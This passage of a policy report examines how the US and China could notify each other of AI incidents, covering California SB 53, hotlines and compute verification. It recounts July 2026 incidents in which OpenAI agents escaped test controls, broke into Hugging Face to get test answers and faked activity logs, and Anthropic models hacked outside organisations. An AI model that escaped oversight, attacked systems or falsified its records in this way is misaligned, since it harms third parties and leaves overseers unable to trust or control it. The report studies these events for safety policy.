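New York's act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's. None of these rules provides for reports to a foreign government in its role as a rival, though California's SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the federal government.

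The deadlines get most of the attention, but SB 53 shows how much depends on the definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage in one incident;
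- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and nobody was hurt, the company would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft. A rival government would want to know about it, and the US government presumably would too.

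The law also counts a model as "frontier" only if training it, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer, so the reporting duty apparently doesn't cover incidents involving those models. California still encourages companies to report them, and its technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

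The report is short and gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company is the first to judge whether to file. Members of the public can also file confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they would rarely know about an incident inside a laboratory.

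### Seven possible triggers

States could choose from a wider range of events than these laws cover.

| Event | Who knows first, and when | How a false alarm could arise | How silence could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | The company, weeks ahead | A routine commercial run looks like a bid for a decisive lead | The company splits the run or stays just under the threshold |
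| Discovery of a dangerous capability | The company's testers, during or after training | A test overstates what the model can do in practice | Nobody tests for it, or managers dispute the result |
| Internal deployment | The company, at the time | Staff are only trying the model out | Use spreads gradually, with no official start |
| Public release | The company in advance, everyone on the day | A minor update looks like a new model | Unlikely |
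| Theft of weights | The thief; the company later, or never | A suspicious transfer turns out to be authorised | The company misses it, or its government suspects the rival |
| Loss of control | The company if its monitoring works, otherwise a victim | A model breaks a rule inside a sealed test | The model hides it, or engineers treat it as an ordinary fault |
| Attack across a border | The victim, who may not know the source | Human hackers look like an AI company's agents | The victim notices nothing, or keeps quiet |

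Companies plan their training runs and releases, so their governments could notify each other in advance, as they do for missile launches. The EU already requires companies to give advance notice of training. That rule works because a company can calculate how much compute it will use before training starts, and because the notice goes to a regulator rather than a competitor. Notice between the United States and China would go to a competitor, so whichever country is ahead has more reason to refuse.

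Even a training run can lack a clear start, because developers may keep training a model for months after the first stage. A rule could use the moment when total compute first passes the threshold, but that may come long after the company has committed to the project.

Notice of a public release would add little for a model that stays on the company's servers, since everyone hears about the release that day. Internal deployment is more useful to know about but much harder to define. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state therefore learns about unreleased models regularly, without anyone having to decide when "deployment" began.

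Dangerous capabilities seem the least suitable for a quick notice between rivals. Testers can disagree in good faith, as METR and Anthropic did over whether the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. A rival notified that a model can now break into well-defended networks would also learn which weights to steal. Governments might do better to send such a notice only after the developer has tightened its security.

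Nobody can give notice of the other three events beforehand, so the deadline for reporting them has to run from discovery. The drawback is that the deadline never begins for a company that doesn't look for incidents.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during internal training and testing. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

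OpenAI's case began on 7 May, when it started a training run for an unreleased model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates, which come from a company talk. Within days, some of the AI agents were leaving messages for each other on an internal server. On 26 May, agents first got indirect internet access. On 26 June they took much fuller control of the server, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw.

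The agents' message board reappeared, and agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the board and 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

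Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). In its notice, Hugging Face said that AI agents had carried out the attack and that the model behind them was "still not known" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI learned of its own role almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

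Four of the seven triggers fit these events, and OpenAI's knowledge lagged behind all but one of them.

| Trigger | What happened | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | New runs on 7 May and 11 June | In advance |
| Loss of control | Unauthorised internet access from 26 May | It noticed irregular activity in May, but acted decisively only on 4 July |
| Dangerous capability | Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw on 26 June | By 4 July |
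| Attack on an outside organisation | The Hugging Face break-in, announced on 16 July | By 21 July |

A report under the first row would have given a rival no information about the danger, since the runs were ordinary until the agents misbehaved. A warning under the second row could have done some good, and OpenAI had grounds for one. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

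Anthropic's case shows the problem with counting from discovery. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed more than 141,000 test records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations did not know that anyone had been in their systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

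Anthropic disclosed the first three within about a week of starting to look, which would meet most of the deadlines above, but it might not have looked without OpenAI's announcement.

California's law did not apply to the OpenAI incident. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the incident met the part of the definition about deception, because METR found that the agents had faked some of their activity logs. The exemption for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Someone would still have had to decide that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable officials could disagree about that.

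OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Two days later, a state report recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

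### What Beijing would have needed

Hugging Face is a Western company. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Chinese investigators would have known that hundreds of AI agents were responsible, but for at least the five days between the two announcements, they would not have known whose agents they were. The American military would have been an obvious suspect.

OpenAI's agents have already reached systems abroad. Mission Local reports that Reuters tied the company to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. In June, during another internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. Germany and Australia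 are American allies and could treat these incidents as accidents, but China would have much less reason to treat a similar incident that way.

Beijing would most urgently need to know that the agents came from a company's test and that no official had ordered the attack. It would also want to know whether the attack was continuing and whether the company had regained control of every copy of the model. Times and network addresses would help Chinese investigators check the American account and find victims who hadn't noticed the attack. A full explanation of why the agents attacked could wait weeks.

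Washington could not have sent such a message without first hearing from OpenAI. The deadlines in the state and EU rules suggest how long that might take. If 4 July had counted as discovery of a reportable incident, the company's report would have been due on 7 July under a 72-hour rule, 9 July under a five-day rule and 19 July under a 15-day rule. Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July. A promise between governments to notify each other within 24 hours achieves little if companies have two weeks to tell their own government. Whether a government can impose a shorter deadline depends partly on its law, which differs between the United States and China.

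An early report might even have prevented the attack. The agents had apparently not yet broken into Hugging Face on 4 July, and a general warning to likely targets could have made a break-in harder.

Beijing would also want an account from someone other than OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published one in late August, but OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but a suspicious government would notice that it leaves out May, when the trouble began.

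### What the proposals would cover

EconoTimes reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent described the incident channel agreed in September as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November, neither side had publicly explained what counted as "serious" or what should happen after a warning.

The most detailed proposal, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that clearly come from a state. Notices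 would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, with no discussion of blame. Civilian agencies would run the channel, which would have three tiers of use and include regular exchanges outside emergencies.

Leaving out blame makes the channel easier to agree on, because neither side would have to confess or accuse. But it could also exclude the most useful fact in the July case, "this was our company's model". A sender could report that fact about its own companies without discussing anyone else's guilt, and the rules should probably allow this explicitly.

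The threshold is a bigger problem. The Hugging Face break-in had limited consequences and needed no large-scale response, so it probably would not have counted as an incident under the IAPS definition, just as it did not under SB 53. Governments might have discussed it in their regular exchanges, but those are not meant for urgent news. Elmgren and Koh call their recommendations provisional, and the threshold is one part worth changing.

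In another IAPS paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that the two countries agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information routinely and review incidents together afterwards. The dialogue would be modelled on talks that the American and Chinese militaries hold about encounters at sea, with company representatives added. Agreeing on definitions could take years, but the governments needn't wait for that to start notifying each other. The joint review is the most valuable addition, since it would let the receiving government ask questions.

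The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on July's OpenAI incident and take questions. It also wants an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, and a narrow joint definition of a "genuine security threat". An event that met this definition would call for steps to slow AI development. If the same definition also governed the phone, officials would hesitate to report anything, since each report might commit them to a slowdown. A separate, much lower threshold for notices would be safer.

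### A lower threshold

Washington and Beijing could borrow the method of the health regulations and ask four questions about an event:

- Has a model acted outside its developer's control, or has someone stolen its weights?
- Has the model reached systems in the other country, or could it?
- Could the other government mistake the event for a deliberate attack?
- Is it still going on, or likely to happen again soon?

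A government would send a notice within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of the questions was yes. On 4 July the answers to at least the first two were yes, because the agents had escaped OpenAI's controls and reached the internet. If a model broke a rule inside a sealed test, only one answer would be yes, and no notice would be required. None of the questions concerns deaths or financial losses, which investigators often can't count in the first few days.

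A test this sensitive would produce many notices about minor events. Suppose that American companies log 100 suspicious events a year, two of them serious, and that the test catches 90% of the serious ones but also flags 10% of the rest. Beijing would get about 12 notices a year, and about ten would be for minor events. These numbers are invented, but the real volume might not be small, since California's governor spoke in November of "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments.

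About one notice a month seems manageable and would give both governments' officials some practice. But they might stop reading the notices carefully, or a nervous official might mistake a routine one for an emergency. A provisional severity rating, like those given to nuclear events, would help with both problems if the sender could revise it later without embarrassment.

Companies would supply the facts and their government would answer the four questions, since a company can't judge what Beijing might mistake for an attack. Each government should also be able to ask about an event it noticed itself and get a first reply within a day, as the WHO can. In July, that would have let a Chinese victim's government ask Washington about the agents on the day it found them. Washington might have had to answer that it didn't know yet, but it could then have asked the few American companies able to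 run such agents.

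## Do hotlines and points of contact work for AI incidents?

A government with something urgent to report needs a way to send it and someone on the other side to answer. The person who answers needs the authority to reply, or quick access to someone who has it. Both sides have to mean the same thing by words such as "agent" or "contained", and the sender has to know what happened.

The line fails if any one of these four conditions is missing. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the line would work about 81% of the time (0.95 to the fourth power). If the sender knew the facts only 30% of the time and nothing else changed, that would fall to about 26%, and better equipment wouldn't raise it. These numbers are invented, and in a real crisis the failures would tend to happen together, because a quarrel that stops ministers from answering also stops their experts from talking.

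When the Moscow hotline opened in 1963, both governments knew what their own forces were doing. With AI, a company usually has the facts.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. In their proposal for an AI incident line, Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence line unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. It never formally suspended the line, but it cancelled several related military talks after the Pelosi visit. Even in calm periods, a call requires 48 hours' notice.

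There is no sign that the equipment failed in any of these cases. Beijing seems to have used silence to show its anger, and Chinese officials may also have had no agreed position to give.

The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an uncomfortable precedent for AI accidents. The United States said it had hit the embassy by mistake because its maps were outdated, and many people in China never believed it. If a US company's AI agents damaged a Chinese hospital network, the US government would again be calling to say that an apparent attack was an accident, and Chinese leaders might again be too angry to answer.

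Military contacts have worked at other times. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He later told the Senate that he had wanted to calm things down. Those calls were easier because nothing had happened that Beijing wanted to punish, and because Milley could speak with authority about what American forces were planning, which he could not have done about a model running on a company's servers.

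### What cyber contacts have shown

Cyber incidents are the nearest precedent. They cross borders quickly, often start on private networks and are hard to trace to a government.

The OSCE states agreed on eleven voluntary confidence-building measures for cyber security in 2013 and five more in 2016. One is for each of the 57 states to name a contact for cyber incidents, and most have done so. The OSCE's staff send test messages to see who replies. The United States and Russia belong to the OSCE, but China does not.

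The United Nations opened a global directory of cyber contacts in May 2024, after its members, including the United States and China, agreed to it by consensus. More than 100 countries had joined by 2025. A country can name a diplomat to speak for its government, an engineer to read the logs, or both. The UN's disarmament office tests the contacts every six months and has run a simulated incident.

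A test message shows that the address is right and that somebody reads it, but not that this person could get permission in the middle of the night to answer a question about a real break-in. There is also little public evidence that the OSCE or UN network has calmed a dispute between rivals. But states contact each other directly and don't have to tell either organization, so the networks may have been more useful than outsiders can see.

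In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged missile notices. The best-known use of this or any other cyber hotline came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning arrived, but nobody knows what it prevented. Stolen emails kept appearing until just before the vote, and Russia denied any part in the theft.

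The United States and China tried something similar in 2015, when they set up a dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline for requests that had stalled. The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016 and once more under a new name in 2017, and then lapsed.

### From the Beijing summit to the incident channel

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no similar statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke instead of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and expected talks on it within four to eight weeks. By late July the two governments were planning to discuss AI during President Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Asia Times (2026).

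The incident line came up in public only days before that visit, when Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover US chip export controls and that Beijing did not initially say whether it would accept the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

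The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own text the next day, and the foreign ministry's list of results is titled *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both versions contain only one sentence about the channel.

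The two texts differ in small ways. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as saying the next round of the dialogue would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November". The White House also says both leaders agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Taken literally, the American version would not cover an accident with a less capable model. Nobody seems to intend that reading, but the difference in terms is a poor start towards a shared vocabulary.

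The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry said two days after its text came out that it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This disagreement needn't harm an emergency line, which can work between governments that disagree about nearly everything else.

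Bessent said at a gala in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and checks on models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list either topic. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

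Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the incident channel nor the November round of the dialogue. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) notes that they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December.

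### What remains undecided

Most of the practical questions were still open in mid-November.

| Question | What the governments had said publicly | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off an alert? | A "serious" incident | Officials may wait while they argue over the word |
| Who answers? | Nothing | An alert could reach an office that can't judge it |
| How fast must they reply? | Warnings should be prompt; no deadline for a reply | Silence could mean a slow office or a refusal |
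| What happens after an alert? | Nothing | The receiver may treat it as a threat or an admission |
| What must companies do? | Nothing | They will often have the only good information |

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the first gap the day after the agreement, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is also concerned about the fourth gap. According to EconoTimes, he argues that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

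The governments also have to decide which line to use when an armed force makes the mistake. At the September summit, they promised to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident from the spring shows how the two lines could overlap. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-linked *Global Times*, summarises a CNN report on the incident. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, but a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the error. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or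 a government system.

If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have needed an explanation from the American military within minutes. The AI specialists could have explained the chatbot's error later. The AI incident line and the military line should therefore be able to pass alerts directly to each other.

### Is the Treasury the wrong office?

Bessent leads the American side because the AI talks grew out of trade negotiations that he was already running. The Asia Society points out that the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and that his small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a say.

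The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows more about testing frontier models than any other American agency. It has voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers, but it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

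The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds one in China as well. Several Chinese ministries and security agencies have a stake in AI, but none has a clear mandate to judge the risks of frontier models.

Elmgren and Koh would put diplomats in charge, with support from technical agencies. The US State Department would lead with help from CAISI, while China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center" modelled on the nuclear risk reduction centres, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. The State Department already has experience running the American nuclear centre.

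A specialist centre seems a better permanent home for the point of contact than the Treasury, but it would fix only a small part of the delay. In OpenAI's accident, the company took 39 days to act decisively after its agents first reached the internet, and until then there was no warning to send. If the Treasury would have needed two days to pass on a warning and a specialist centre half a day, the centre would have saved a day and a half.

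No hotline can keep up with the software either, since hundreds of agents can work through a network while officials are still looking for an interpreter. But a message can be useful after the damage is done if it arrives before the other government decides how to respond, which often takes much longer. After hackers disabled a satellite network used in Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments took about eleven weeks to formally blame Russia. A line that takes two days could therefore prevent a mistaken reprisal in a calm period, but it might be far too slow in a tense one, since the forces preparing to board the Chinese ship were perhaps hours or minutes from acting.

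A government could save time by sending a first message before it has established the facts. Washington could say that it had ordered no attack, was asking its companies about the incident, and would report again in twelve hours. The official sending this would need authority and a quick check that no American agency was responsible, but would not need to know how the model works. Bessent is well placed to send it because the president listens to him and his Chinese counterparts already know him. Technical contacts could take over once the company had supplied times and network addresses. The UN directory would suit this well because it pairs diplomats with engineers.

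For a hotline to help, the first message would have to be true and the other state would have to believe it. If an American agency had secretly carried out an attack, the American officials on the hotline might not know and could wrongly deny it. After one false assurance, the other state would have little reason to believe the next one, even if it were true.

The link to trade could cause more trouble than the Treasury's lack of expertise. If the same people handle tariffs and AI alerts, either government may be tempted to let the alerts lapse during a trade dispute, as China did with military talks because of tensions over Taiwan. But Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips, and he asked for more communication on AI. This is limited evidence, because China was hosting the summit and a quiet line between officials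 would be easier to cut.

### The case for habit

Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges to keep the channel "operationally warm". In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". On this view, the exact definition of an incident matters less than whether the people at each end have dealt with each other before. Someone who hears from the same counterpart every month learns what that person means by "contained" and can tell when a message is unusual. They can also ask questions that would sound like accusations from a stranger.

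Routine traffic appears to help a hotline keep working when relations are bad. The best evidence comes from the nuclear centres, where staff work around the clock and handle routine notices, so a message is an ordinary event. Washington and Moscow still exchange missile launch notices despite the war in Ukraine. The leaders' line between Washington and Beijing was meant for emergencies, and nobody answered it in two of them. Routine use may not fully explain the difference, since Russia and China are different governments and an agreement requires the missile notices.

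Regular talks can also end quickly. The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and did not continue after the American president changed. The Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because the participants were generalist diplomats and White House officials with no technical institution to continue the work. The cybercrime dialogue had already lapsed in much the same way. A government may also cancel regular meetings to show displeasure, precisely because the other side values them.

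Even governments in the habit of talking can't share facts that a company hasn't noticed or hasn't passed on. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home, but argue that waiting for one would take too long. They are probably right, because the countries can develop domestic reporting and a channel between them at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

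The United States and China could start by each naming one diplomat and one engineer, with deputies for nights and holidays, and exchanging a test message every month. Some tests should be unannounced and include a question that the contact has to take to a company, because that step is the most likely to fail. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January 2027, although both leaders had agreed to maintain it. If the contacts kept answering during a tariff dispute, that would be better evidence that the channel works than successful tests in a quiet month.

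## What could take the place of visiting observers and limits on exercises?

Observers at an army exercise compare what the host has told them with what they can see. If the host announced that 18,000 troops would practise river crossings, two officers can judge within a few days whether that is roughly true. They can also spot things the host left out, such as large stocks of live ammunition or field hospitals that a training exercise wouldn't need. Preparations for an attack are hard to hide from trained officers nearby, although what they see can't prove that the host is peaceful.

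The same two officers would learn very little in a data centre. They would see rows of cabinets, cables and cooling pipes, which look the same whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. The operator could also switch the chips to different work as soon as the visitors left.

An electricity meter would help a little. The operator declares which jobs it ran, an inspector works out how much energy they should have taken, and any extra energy used may have gone to undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work this check could miss. The energy used per operation depends on the chip, its built-in software and its cooling, so the inspector would have to rerun the declared jobs on similar equipment. In the easiest case, using more chips of the same type, the measurements agreed to within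 a few per cent. On a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 3% could conceal the use of 3,000 of them. A bigger problem is that a cheat can run the hidden work with number formats and ways of moving data that use less energy, and the meter can't show which ones it chose. According to the paper, no verifier can do this kind of check today.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more favourable to power monitoring, rating it highly for a treaty, along with registers of chips and physical inspections, because all three resemble what nuclear inspectors do. That seems optimistic if the aim is to learn what a busy site is working on.

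### Testing a rival's model on its own premises

The closest equivalent to watching an exercise is a hosted evaluation. The country that has the model keeps it on its own machines, and foreign testers try it out under agreed rules. Washington and Beijing have announced nothing of the kind, though they reportedly plan to exchange testing methods. A session might go like this:

1. Both sides agree on one question, such as whether the model can break into a copy of a power company's network. They also agree on the tools and the amount of computing it may use.
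2. The host loads the model onto isolated machines and gives the visitors a fingerprint of the weights. This is a short number calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight.
3. The visitors bring tasks that the host hasn't seen, so that nobody can prepare the model for them.
4. Both sides watch the test, and the host keeps the full record under a joint seal.
5. The visitors take home only the agreed result, such as "three successes in 50 attempts".

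If a model succeeds at a task in a test, it can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, partly because the host can make a model look weak. Even a test run honestly can't rule out rare behaviour. If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 test sessions, the true rate of harmful sessions is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a million sessions a day could still produce up to about 1,000 harmful ones a day.

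The easiest way for a country to cheat is to present a different model. A matching fingerprint shows that today's file is the same as last month's, but not that it is the country's best model or the one its army uses.

Hosted evaluations also reveal information about both sides. The visitors' tasks show what they are worried about, and perhaps which hacking techniques they know. The visitors learn from the results how good the host's model is, which the leading country may most want to keep secret.

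Software could replace visiting observers. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The auditor examines private files, answers an outsider's questions about them and signs the answers. A limit on the number of questions keeps what each session reveals about the files to about 80 bits, the equivalent of 80 yes-or-no answers.

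Limiting the amount of information that can get out protects large secrets, such as a model's weights, much better than small ones. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal them under such a limit. But nine bits are enough to pick out one day of the year, such as the day a company plans to start its next training run.

The United States and China would also have to agree on whose AI model acts as the auditor. In one version of the system, the company that provides the auditing model sees some of the private data, and neither government is likely to accept a company from the other country in that role.

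Politics may rule out hosted evaluations before any of these technical problems arise. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander describe giving China access to the latest American models, even for defensive purposes, as "politically radioactive". They propose that the two countries exchange testing methods and ways to reduce risks, with neither side making concessions in return.

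An open-weight model would be a good place for the United States and China to start. Both could download the same model, run the same harmless tests at home and compare results. This would reveal nothing about secret models, but it would show whether American and Chinese testers get the same answer when they follow the same instructions. Both countries would need to know that before relying on a hosted test.

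### Proving what the chips did

Attestation uses hardware or cryptography to prove a claim about how chips were used. In the neatest version, the chip itself would sign a record of every job. But both governments would have to trust the chip's maker, and China has little reason to trust records from an American chip, just as the United States has little reason to trust records from a Huawei one.

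Several designs from 2026 try to avoid this problem by checking the data that enters and leaves the building. They work on the same principle as the sensor at the missile factory gate, which checked what came out without showing how the factory worked. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. Engineers fit splitters to the data centre's optical cables, so that both sides get a copy of the traffic. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, calls this a "Glass Perimeter".
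2. Devices on the cables store fingerprints of the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this for everything that passes in or out. The fingerprints are raw evidence, which someone still has to match to the declared work.
3. The operator declares which jobs produced the traffic.
4. Both sides run some of the jobs again and check that the results match. In Cankaya (2026), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, each side supplies chips that it trusts itself, and the system compares their answers.
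5. A confidential auditing system releases only the conclusion.

If everything works, repeating a sample of jobs shows that the data center did the work its operator declared. How reliably this catches a lie depends on how many jobs the two sides repeat. Suppose they repeat a random 1%. If the operator has disguised a secret training run as 500 ordinary jobs, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the operator needed only 50 false jobs, the chance is about 61%. The method would therefore catch large violations much more reliably than small ones.

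An operator could also claim that some of its chips were broken or idle while secretly using them. The electricity meter would help detect this, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. It would also be hard to protect all of a company's secrets, because the amount and timing of the traffic could show how busy the company is, and its code has to enter the auditing system before anyone can repeat its jobs.

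The bigger weakness is that a state could do the forbidden work in another building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that outsiders could detect a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. It notes that this estimate rests on a single analysis and that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. Smaller sites may be detectable too, but nobody has shown how small. Training methods also keep improving, so a run that needs a very large site today may later fit in one small enough for outsiders to miss.

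None of these systems is ready for two rival states to use. According to the LessWrong post, the Glass Perimeter is in "early development stages", though the remaining work should require engineering rather than a scientific breakthrough. Cankaya relies on repeated computation and physical monitoring for now, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable". These proofs show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the field is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them.

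### Filterability

All the designs above try to reveal one fact from inside a building while keeping everything else there secret. Daley calls this property filterability. A monitoring system has it if the fact that shows compliance can be separated from the secrets around it, and if the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see does not meet this standard.

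The neutron detector that told two identical-looking Soviet missiles apart came close to this, because it let inspectors answer one question about a missile without opening it. Checking warheads has been much harder. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that American and Soviet agreements concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers, and that checking warheads without revealing their design is a long-standing problem. Physicists were still proposing solutions in 2026. That is discouraging for AI, which, unlike a warhead, may change while someone measures it.

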